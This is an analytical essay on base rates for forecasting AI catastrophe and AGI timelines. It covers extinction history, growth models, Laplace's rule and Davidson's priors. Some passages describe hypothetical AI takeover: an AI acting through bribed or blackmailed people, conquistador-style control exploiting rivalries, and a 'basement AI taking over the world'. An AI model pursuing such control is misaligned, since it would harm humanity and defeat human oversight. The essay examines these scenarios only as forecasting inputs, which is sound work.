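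A forecaster could adjust predicted AI dates for past optimism, as planners adjust budgets for past cost overruns. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, 22 years after the study, and the sceptics' was 2450. The chess milestone that Simon and Newell predicted took about four times as long as they expected. Multiplying the concerned group's 22 years by four would move its date to 2111, too late for the displacement to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but multiplying by three would move it only to 2089. One chess prediction is not enough evidence to decide which factor to use.

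When more recent forecasts have been wrong, they have often predicted progress too late. In the 2022 tournament that preceded the study, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Moving the 2022 forecasts later to correct for the optimism of the 1960s would have made them less accurate.

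### Slow adoption of new technologies

Several sceptics argued that even after somebody invents a very powerful AI, the world will take a long time to adopt it. Blake noted that old technologies often last longer than predicted because people are attached to them or still find them useful. Some of the concerned participants found this persuasive. Quentin thought the delay in fitting AI into the economy was the sceptics' most interesting point.

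Electricity is the classic example of slow adoption. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century (Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, 1990). They took about another twenty years to reach half. The largest gains came when owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine could have its own motor. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) found an average lag of 45 years between invention and adoption across 15 technologies in 166 countries. If that lag applied to a transformative AI invented in 2050, the typical country would adopt it in 2095.

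But the lag has been getting shorter, and most people can use a new AI model without buying any equipment. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers and the internet spread more slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reply that trying a tool is much easier than reorganising a hospital or a court around it, and they expect the larger effects to take decades.

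They may well be right about hospitals, but a dangerous AI might not need wide adoption. Flint, a sceptic, thought AI would first have to become a major physical presence in people's lives. Quentin answered that AI could act through computer systems, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed. Forecasters can use the history of adoption to estimate how long a technology takes to change most workplaces, but the risk may depend on what a single system can do.

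### Growth over two centuries and over ten thousand years

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about 200 years, and never by as much as 15% in any of them. Sceptics see this as a reason to doubt that AI will bring a sudden break. When the 2023 participants estimated the chance of growth above 15% in at least one year by 2070, the sceptics' median was 2% and the concerned group's was 43%. The highest estimate among the sceptics was 11%, below the concerned group's lowest of 15%. Even so, Wesley, from the concerned group, wrote that "many reference classes point hard against transformative growth".

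Over a longer period, growth looks much less steady. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes history as a series of constant growth rates with abrupt jumps between them. In the round figures Hanson later used, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became nearly 280 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. After a third jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

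The rate of such jumps depends on the period over which they are counted. Two in the roughly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* is less than 0.1% per century, but counting only the 10,000 years since farming began gives 2% per century. Hanson preferred to count in doublings. The foraging and farming eras each had roughly seven to nine, and the industrial era has already had about as many, so on this count another jump could come soon. But he had only two completed eras to learn from. A sceptic can also point out that humanity survived both jumps.

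In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a smooth curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In this kind of curve, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. For example, if the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125 years. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 2,000 years, after which output would be infinite. That is impossible, so the pattern has to break at some point. But according to Karnofsky, projecting Roodman's curve forward gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

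The curve has a plausible explanation. Xander, a concerned participant, explained that for most of history a larger population had more ideas, the ideas produced more resources, and the resources fed a still larger population. This loop weakened in the twentieth century, when people in rich countries stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI that could do research would restore the loop, since people can build data centres much faster than they can raise children. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible by 2100.

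Ben Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that estimates of output thousands of years ago are largely guesswork, and that a single jump at the Industrial Revolution might explain the reliable figures about as well as continuous acceleration does. Growth has also slowed since the 1960s, when the curve implies it should have sped up. Karnofsky suggests that the past two centuries could be a "blip", but that would mean treating a long period, and the only one with good measurements, as an exception.

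Another objection from economists doesn't depend on ancient data. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that the tasks people find hardest to improve can hold back the whole economy. Suppose a company's work takes 100 hours, and AI reduces 80 of them to almost nothing. The other 20 hours remain, so the company can produce at most five times as much. If the whole economy made that gain over twenty years, it would add about 8% a year to growth. Over ten years it would add about 17%, enough to pass the 2023 study's threshold. If AI could do 95 of the 100 hours, the gain would be twentyfold, which would add about 16% a year even over twenty years. The forecast therefore depends on how much work remains for people and how quickly AI takes over the rest.

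Recent estimates vary widely because they rest on different assumptions about what AI will automate and how much that will save. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of tasks AI could affect (about 20%), the share of those that companies would find profitable to automate (23%), and the cost savings on each automated task (about 14%). He based these inputs on early language models, which today's systems far surpass. But even if the share of automated tasks rose from under 5% to 50%, the same savings per task would add only about 0.7% a year over the decade. To get explosive growth, a forecaster has to assume that AI makes tasks vastly cheaper or does new research, and Acemoglu's calculation includes neither.

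Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti included automated research in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which they circulated in the winter of 2025–26. Growth in their model speeds up slowly because people still do some essential tasks. Output is only about 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and about 19% higher by 2060. GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, gives much faster growth because it assumes that enough computing power can eventually automate almost everything.

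The economic data so far fit the slower models better. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for about 92% of American growth in the first half of that year. But most of this investment went into building computing capacity, and it doesn't show that AI had made other businesses more productive. The faster models also predict little change until AI can do most kinds of work, so ordinary growth in 2025 is only weak evidence against them.

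People who agreed about growth might still disagree about catastrophe. Of the 22 participants in 2023, ten thought growth above 15% would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Vincent thought AI useful enough to produce such growth would have a lot in common with AI powerful enough to be deadly. Stella noted that the question excluded production by AI outside human control, so such growth would mean that people had learned to control very capable systems.

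### Other species after humans arrived

The concerned group's central comparison is with the animals that lived alongside humans as we became the dominant species. There is good evidence that we contributed to their extinction. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* compared losses of large mammals across the world. At least 30% of the large mammals died out in all but three of the areas where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, as in Australia and the Americas. No area in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13%, perhaps because the animals there had evolved alongside humans. The history of human settlement explained 64% of the variation in losses, while the best model that used only climate explained 20%.

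The rate depends greatly on which animals a forecaster counts. *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (Barnosky et al., 2004) reports that South America lost about 83% of its genera of large mammals. Among mammals of all sizes, *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts 351 species that have gone extinct since the start of the Late Pleistocene, about 130,000 years ago. PHYLACINE, a database of mammals, lists 5,831 species known from that period, so about 6% of them have gone extinct.

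For a wider group, *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* evaluated 29,400 vertebrate species and put the number lost since 1900 at about 543, or roughly 2%. Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, considered all known species, of which there are roughly two million. The official list recorded 882 extinctions since 1500, or 0.04%, but Cowie and his colleagues thought most extinctions of snails, insects and other small animals had gone unnoticed, and estimated the true share at 7.5% to 13%.

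| Cases counted | Period | Share extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Genera of large mammals in South America | Late Pleistocene onwards | 83% |
| Large mammals in the worst-hit part of sub-Saharan Africa | Late Pleistocene onwards | 13% |
| All mammal species | about 130,000 years | 6% |
| All vertebrate species | since 1900 | about 2% |
| All known species, recorded extinctions only | since 1500 | 0.04% |
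| All known species, with an estimate for unrecorded ones | since 1500 | 7.5–13% |

The highest figure in the table is about 2,000 times the lowest. The rows also cover different periods, which matters because the disputed claim is about the next 74 years. If South America's large mammals disappeared at a constant rate over 5,000 years, the chance of any one genus dying out within a given 74 years was about 2.6%, or 12% if the process took 1,000 years. Extinction could also happen much faster. Polynesians settled New Zealand around 1300, and all nine species of moa, the large flightless birds they hunted, were gone within about 150 years. A concerned forecaster can reasonably say that AI would act faster than Stone Age hunters, but that assumption comes from an argument about AI, not from the reference class.

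Participant 7, from the concerned group, lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after looking into this history and finding it less bleak than expected. The study's main text describes the history as that of non-human species after humans arose, while an appendix describes it as that of other species of the genus *Homo*. The change is equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 in favour of safety. A participant who relied only on this reference class would have changed their forecast much more, since switching from large mammals to all mammals cuts the rate by more than a factor of ten.

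Other human species may be the closest match for a contest between intelligent beings. At least four of them, including the Neanderthals, were alive when *Homo sapiens* began to spread out of Africa, and none survives today. That gives an extinction rate of 100%, but from only a handful of cases, and researchers still dispute how far our ancestors were responsible. The Neanderthals also didn't vanish completely, since most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have inherited around 2% of their DNA from them.

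Whether the cause of these extinctions would apply to AI is less clear. Humans hunted large animals for food and took over their land. The losses were also very selective. *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction* (Lister, 2011) notes that they affected only large mammals and were not comparable to the great mass extinctions, which removed 75% or more of all species. Large mammals breed slowly and often had small populations. Humans number more than eight billion, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list such traits as protection against extinction. Blake added that nobody has ever tried to kill every cockroach, although many people would like them gone.

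Concerned participants answered that an AI would not have to want people dead. Teshi expected humans to lose control of the planet's future much as other mammals lost it to us. Evidence from surviving species gives this some support. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used DNA to reconstruct the population histories of 139 surviving large animal species and found declines in 91% of them. It estimated that the total number of large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years. If the outcome being considered is severe decline instead of extinction, the comparison is very grim even for the species that survived. Cattle and chickens are more numerous than ever, but only because people find them useful.

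The concerned group didn't apply the highest of these rates directly. Its median forecast was an 88% chance that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. If that development carried an 83% risk of extinction, the overall risk would be 73%, more than three times the group's final median of 20%. The rate for all mammals would imply an overall risk of about 5%.

### Encounters between unequal societies

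Writers worried about AI also compare its arrival to a technologically stronger society meeting a weaker one. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimate in *Earth System Impacts of the European Arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (2019) that the population of the Americas fell by about 90%, from roughly 60 million, in little more than a century after Europeans arrived. By 1914 European states controlled about 90% of Africa.

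Most of the deaths in the Americas came from diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity, and AI would not carry those diseases by accident. Daniel Kokotajlo considered this objection in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). His third example is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 with at most a few thousand men. Disease did not help him, because the people of the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. Kokotajlo argued that better ships and weapons, experience of earlier conquests and skill at exploiting local rivalries could give a small force control of a large region.

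Choosing only these famous successes makes the rate look far too high. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men to conquer it, and only four of them survived. Japan and Ethiopia kept their independence in the nineteenth century, partly by acquiring modern weapons. Cortés depended on thousands of local allies, so an AI in his position would presumably need human help too, at least at first.

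The choice of outcome matters even more here than it does for animals. Loss of control was common, and the collapse in the Americas was among the worst disasters in history, but the survivors have tens of millions of descendants today. Even the conquest of the Americas would not count as an existential catastrophe by the 2023 study's million-year standard.

### The classes and their rates

Only the first row converts directly into a probability of extinction by 2100. The others measure a different outcome, cover a different period or depend on powerful AI having already arrived.

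| Class and main users | Cases and outcome counted | Rate | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction (sceptics) | 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*; extinction | Probably below 0.085% by 2100, almost certainly below 0.5% | Excludes new dangers |
| Failed alarms (sceptics) | Population bomb, Halley's Comet, Y2K; predicted disaster | 0 of 3 | Tiny sample, chosen for its failures |
| Early AI forecasts (sceptics) | Three predictions from 1957 and 1965; success by the stated date | 0 of 3 | Many recent forecasts were too slow |
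| Technology adoption (sceptics) | 15 technologies in 166 countries; time from invention to adoption | 45 years on average | One system could be dangerous without wide use |
| Steady growth (sceptics) | About 200 years; world growth above 15% | 0 of 200 | Leaves out earlier jumps in growth |
| Growth revolutions (concerned) | Farming and industry; a jump to much faster growth | 2 in 10,000 years | Two cases, and humanity survived both |
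| Animals after humans arrived (concerned) | From South America's large mammals to all known species; extinction | 83% to 0.04% | Depends on the denominator, and AI may have no similar motive |
| Other human species (concerned) | At least four species; disappearance | 100% | Few cases, disputed cause |
| Unequal societies (concerned) | The Americas after 1492, Africa by 1914; population loss, loss of control | About 90% in each | Disease, and few complete extinctions |

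## Setting a starting probability from elapsed time alone

Choosing a different set of past cases can change a base rate a thousandfold, so some forecasters try to avoid using similar cases. They use only how long something has lasted, or how long people have tried to achieve something and failed. Philosophers have used this approach to argue that the present century is very unlikely to be the most important in history. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a related method to estimate when AI will match people at almost every mental task.

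### The most influential century

If AI will decide humanity's whole future this century, then we live at a turning point in history. The philosopher William MacAskill questioned that claim in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He noted that people who care most about the very distant future tend to give it a probability above 10%, but he thought the starting probability should be far lower. Suppose civilisation lasts for n centuries and one of them is the most influential. Before considering what is special about our own century, we should give it the same chance as any other, 1/n. With a million centuries, that is one in a million.

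MacAskill (2022), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, concludes that the claim that we are living at the hinge of history has an extremely low starting probability, and that the evidence for it is too weak to make up for this. He adds that people's power to influence events has been growing and will probably keep growing, which would give later generations more influence than we have. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, points out that the low starting probability depends on treating ourselves as a random sample from our reference class. MacAskill's class is everyone who will ever live, most of whom have not been born yet.

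Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, replied to the 2019 post that an even spread over all centuries is the wrong prior, and that earlier centuries should get more of the probability. One reason is that people who live early can close off the choices of people who live later, by causing extinction or by fixing a set of values that nobody can later change. Under Laplace's rule, derived below, if humanity has gone N centuries without such an event, the chance of one in the next century is 1/(N + 2). Counting the 100 centuries since farming began gives about 1%, and counting the 2,000 centuries for which *Homo sapiens* has certainly existed gives about 0.05%. Both are far above one in a million, though they differ by a factor of 20.

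According to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that other priors would favour the claim more, and mentions that extinction or a permanent fixing of values would reduce the number of future people to compare ourselves with. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the argument against the risk from AI, because the figure of one in a million assumes a million centuries of civilisation, and so assumes the survival they are trying to show. If people died out in 2100, our species would have lasted only two or three thousand centuries.

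Karnofsky found the objection close to his own biggest past doubt about the "most important century", and worked through the numbers. Depending on which ancestors count as human, people have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the total will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so the starting probability for any one century is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. But for most of the past there were very few people and technology hardly advanced. Karnofsky therefore asked when humanity might launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy. If it will do so in the next 1,000 centuries, or has a 10% chance of doing so in the next 100, then the chance that it happens in any given century of that period is about 1 in 1,000.

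Karnofsky's estimate for this century was 15–30%. He reached it by giving transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrived, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans would stop being the main force in world events, and if that happened, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a galactic civilisation lasting billions of years. He admitted that his estimate was still about 100 times higher than his recalculated starting probability, "so there's still a burden of proof". It is actually 150 to 300 times higher, so by Bayes' rule he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430.

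Some of that evidence comes from economic history. Karnofsky notes that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and that it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. If the most important century is one of those, and each is equally likely, ours has about a 1 in 80 chance. That lowers the likelihood ratio he still needs to between 14 and 34. MacAskill has some sympathy for this argument but thinks it shows only that the most important time may come in the next few thousand years. Karnofsky still needs evidence about AI itself to single out the present century.

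Karnofsky also distrusts the 1/n argument because somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and the argument would reliably convince those people that they don't. However, if people in each of 1,000 centuries used the argument, they would be right in 999 of them. They would be wrong in the one century where a mistake would do the most harm, which is a good reason to take precautions but doesn't raise the probability of living in that century.

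Mogensen also argues that MacAskill left important ambiguities in what "influential" means. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good people could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, instead of investing them for later. By that measure, a century in which a disaster killed everyone might not be influential at all if nobody could have stopped it. A low probability that we live at the most influential time therefore does not imply a low probability of catastrophe.

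### Laplace's rule and the first-year chance

A forecaster can also use elapsed time to estimate when a technology will arrive. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. He asked what that person should have expected in 2021.

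The basic model described in Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Laplace dealt with a similar problem when he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start.

For a given p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/(N + 1), and the average chance of N + 1 failures in a row is 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives (N + 1)/(N + 2), the chance of another failure next year after N years of failure. The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(N + 2).

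Before anyone has tried, N is zero and the chance of success in the first year is 1/2. Davidson thought this was far too high for AGI. It implies a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI within ten years of starting, although very ambitious projects rarely succeed that quickly. Laplace's rule also gives too high a probability, roughly even odds, that someone will knock down a month-old building within another month, because it ignores that most buildings stand for decades.

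Davidson's solution was to choose a more reasonable first-year chance and write it as 1/(1 + b). A larger b puts more of the starting probability on small values of p, and the chance of N failures in a row becomes b/(b + N). Laplace's rule is the case where b is 1. To find the chance that n more years fail after N already have, we divide b/(b + N + n) by b/(b + N), which leaves (b + N)/(b + N + n). The chance of at least one success in those n years is then:

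**1 − (b + N)/(b + N + n)**

From 1956 to 2020, 65 years passed without success, and 16 more remained until the end of 2036. With Laplace's first-year chance of 1/2, b is 1 and the formula gives 1 − 66/82, or about 20%. With a first-year chance of 1/300, b is 299 and the formula gives 1 − 364/380, or about 4%. The table also includes results from the formula for the first century of research and for the years from 2027 to 2100.

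| First-year chance | Success within the first 100 years | By 2036, if none by the end of 2020 | By 2100, if none by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 20% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

People often argue that AGI is unlikely to come soon because researchers have tried to build it for decades without success. In this model, that argument is weak unless AGI looked easy to begin with. If the first-year chance was 1/300, 65 years of failure lower the chance for the following year only to 1/365. Someone who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2036 on these grounds must have expected, before research began, that it would take many centuries. The failures do limit high forecasts, since the model gives at most about 20% by 2036, however high the first-year chance was.

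The formula also involves a choice about how readily failures should change a forecaster's mind. Davidson expresses this as a number of imaginary successes seen before the start, and the formula assumes one such success. Using half a success instead would double the weight of each failure, but would lower the 4.2% probability only to 3.6%.

### How the reference class returns

Elapsed time can't supply the first-year chance, so Davidson estimated it from reference classes. He considered ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most relevant class. He listed 11 successful examples of scientific and technological progress, which had taken a median of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed, he allowed for a first-year chance from 1/3,000 to 1/50, with 1/300 as a cautious estimate.

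Davidson's other classes mostly gave upper limits. If the first-year chance for AGI were much above 1/100, the same reasoning applied to other technologies that scientists are pursuing would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Treating AGI as a transformation of work and society, which has happened twice before, gave a limit of about 1/130. He found his best data on famous mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 of these a year, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a central figure of 1/300, but he called all the arguments "fairly weak". His reviewers suggested other classes that might have given very different answers, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold.

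The start date depends on a similar judgment, because it decides which past efforts count as attempts at AGI. Davidson tried five dates:

| Date when attempts began | First-year chance 1/100 | First-year chance 1/300 | First-year chance 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956, the start of the field | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
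| 1945, the first digital computer | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650, when philosophers began to describe reasoning with symbols | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

*Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020.*

The last row depends on counting a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern ones. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this weighting raised the forecast from 0.22% to 3.1%. A sceptic who moves the start date back therefore gets a very low forecast only by also assuming that ancient people were as likely to build AGI in a given year as people are now.

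The choice of unit matters more than the start date. Davidson also ran his calculation using each 1% increase in the total work AI researchers have ever done as the unit, instead of each year. He estimated that the field was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. At 11%, the total grows more than fivefold between 2020 and 2036, while the number of elapsed years grows by only about a quarter, from 65 to 81. Changing the unit raised his central forecast from 4% to 8%.

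Davidson then counted each 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop an AI system as one attempt, and the central forecast rose to about 15%. This calculation depended on how much developers would spend. Training GPT-3, the largest system in his data, had cost around $4.6 million, and he assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the lower figure 13 years early. Faster growth raises the forecast by bringing more attempts before 2036, but it also lowers the forecast because more attempts have already failed.

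Davidson combined the three units, giving them equal weight at the start and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that gave a high probability of AGI by 2020. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More sceptical choices gave 1% and 5%, and more aggressive ones gave 18% and 35%.

These figures make Karnofsky's forecast of transformative AI by 2100 look much less extraordinary than his forecast that this is the most important century. If we treat AGI and transformative AI as equivalent, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 8 to get from 20% to his two-thirds chance of transformative AI. If we put Davidson's 20% into Karnofsky's calculation and keep his other two steps at 50%, the chance that this is the most important century is between 5% and 10%, compared with 0.1% when the probability was spread over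 future centuries. Both starting probabilities rely mainly on elapsed time, but the first is at least 50 times the second because Davidson counted years of AI research and Karnofsky counted centuries of civilisation.

### Criticisms and later changes

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method "useless", arguing that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability that affects every later year. The complaint is partly fair. Nobody could have built AGI in 1956, and a constant chance of success poorly describes research in which each advance depends on earlier ones.

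Davidson tested how much this matters by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same as before. The new model gave almost no chance of success in the early years, but after about 50 years the two models' estimates were within a factor of two of each other.

They agree only because Davidson's person in isolation doesn't know how many steps are left. Suppose she learned that at the end of 2020 three separate breakthroughs were still missing, all sought since 1956. Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, and multiplying the three chances gives 0.8% for all of them. As with the ten steps of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the product is too low if the breakthroughs tend to arrive together, and we can't tell from elapsed time whether they do.

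Another objection, from a reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, is that the method would also predict other remarkable technologies, since the same reference classes include mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medical progress fast enough to outrun ageing. Davidson had anticipated this, which is why he capped the first-year chance. If there were 20 such projects, each with a 4.2% chance of success over 16 years, we should expect about 0.8 successes in that time, which isn't absurd. Davidson suggested that a better test would be to list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most and see how well the method would have forecast them, but his report doesn't include such a test.

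Another comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* used MacAskill's idea of a random sample to argue for an earlier date. Suppose the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive keeps doubling until it arrives. Half of them will then live within about one doubling time of its arrival, so a random member of the group should expect AGI soon. This nearly reverses MacAskill's conclusion that our time is probably not special, because it compares us with people who think about AI timing rather than with everyone who will ever live.

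The method's biggest weakness is that Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and what experts expect. He recognised that this made his forecasts for the first few years too high, since the systems of 2021 were clearly far from AGI. He therefore calculated in advance that his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025. Nobody had built AGI that met his demanding definition by then, so his method now supports the lower figure.

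Between 2021 and 2025, AI systems went from struggling with school mathematics to gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Davidson's model doesn't account for progress short of AGI, so those years count only as five more failures. Someone who had watched the field had good reason to raise their forecast, even though someone who knew only that AGI had not arrived would have been right to lower theirs. In 2023 Davidson himself moved to a more detailed model, which starts from estimates of how much computation AGI would need. His 2021 figures are best used as starting probabilities that a forecaster then adjusts using the evidence about AI.

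### Arrival and harm

Davidson's priors cover only the arrival of AGI, not whether it does harm. A sceptic who accepted his 20% chance of AGI by 2100 and put the overall risk of catastrophe at 0.12% would have to give AGI, once built, a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. The concerned group's median risk was 20%, so if they accepted Davidson's figure, they would have to consider catastrophe certain once AGI existed. If we treat their 88% forecast for AI that surpasses people as a forecast of AGI, they needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 29 to move from Davidson's 20% to 88%.

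Elapsed time does not help estimate the harm, because people have not yet lived alongside AGI for a year. N is zero, so the chance of catastrophe within the first n years depends entirely on the first-year chance that the forecaster chooses. If that chance is 1 in 100, the risk over the first 50 years is about 34%. If it is 1 in 10,000, the risk is about 0.5%.

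## Choosing among reference classes and combining them

Forecasters can start from past disasters or from elapsed time, but either way they must decide which cases resemble the arrival of very capable AI. Philosophers have been looking for a rule for this choice since the nineteenth century.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The English logician John Venn gave an early example of the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance* (first published in 1866). Suppose, he wrote, that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. Should he go to Madeira? Both rates can be correct, and the rate for Englishmen with consumption could still be almost anything.

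In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed the best-known rule, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that class is consumptive Englishmen who moved to Madeira. If nobody has counted them, Reichenbach thought their rate could not be deduced from the rates for the two broader classes, and he advised collecting more cases of the narrow kind.

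The rule works well for an insurer, who can narrow the class from all drivers to those in one city, then to young ones with fast cars, and stop when there are too few drivers for reliable statistics. For AI, the narrowest class is something like "species that built machines more capable than themselves". It has no known members, and nobody can follow Reichenbach's advice to collect more data.

The forecaster then has to widen the class by dropping one of its features. If she drops "machines", she gets species that met a more capable species, the class the concerned group uses. If she drops "more capable than themselves", she gets species that built machines. Humans are the only known member of that class, and they have survived every machine they have built so far, which favours the sceptics' view. The two groups disagree mostly about which feature to drop, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't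 cover that choice.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency. Laplace's definition counts equally possible cases, but the count depends on how someone sorts the possibilities, as it did with his urns. Other philosophers define probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and that tendency depends on which features we count as part of the set-up.

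Hájek argues that treating probability as a degree of belief does not avoid the reference class problem. If any degree of belief is allowed, Smith's doctor can simply report how confident he feels, but that gives Smith no reason to follow his advice. If the belief has to fit the evidence, the doctor must decide which statistics it should fit, which raises the same problem. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*.

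Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to some condition, such as being English or having tuberculosis. On this view, the sceptics and the concerned group could each be right about the probability for their own reference class. They would still need to agree on which probability to act on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem when statisticians make a great many predictions, although they can't solve it for an individual case. Suppose one hospital model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a complication and another gives the same patients 30%. The hospital can wait to see whether the number of complications is closer to 100 or 300, then correct the worse model. Nobody can run the equivalent check on forecasts of human extinction, because there is only one humanity.

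### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The economist Robin Hanson applied the outside view to machine intelligence in his June 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity*. He added two earlier jumps in growth, the first animal brains and the first humans, to those that came with farming and industry, and judged that the world was perhaps already overdue for another. He expected the change to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month.

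He also drew a reassuring conclusion from the same four cases. The pioneers of each new kind of growth had gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than the previous pioneers had. Britain started the industrial revolution, for example, but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. Hanson thought this was partly because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another. He therefore expected only moderate inequality next time, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". His reference class thus supports the concerned group on the speed of change and the sceptics on the danger of a takeover.

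Hanson ended by warning that people who dislike an outside view usually argue that their own case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom, so readers should expect similar "excuses" about AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the next day with *The Outside View’s Domain*, a dialogue based on Plato's *Phaedo*. In the original, Socrates argues that waking comes from sleeping, so life must come from death, and therefore souls survive. Yudkowsky added a sceptical listener, Phaecrinon, who objects that death and sleep are different. Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. Phaecrinon asks why death isn't more like a candle that burns out, and Plato can only answer that the comparison with sleep is self-evident.

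Yudkowsky argued that the outside view has worked well on tasks that people repeat under similar conditions, such as writing textbooks or doing the Christmas shopping, because the same causes of delay recur even if nobody can list them in advance. Engineers often do better with an inside view. For example, those who planned the first Moon landing understood the parts of the spacecraft well enough to calculate how a new combination would behave.

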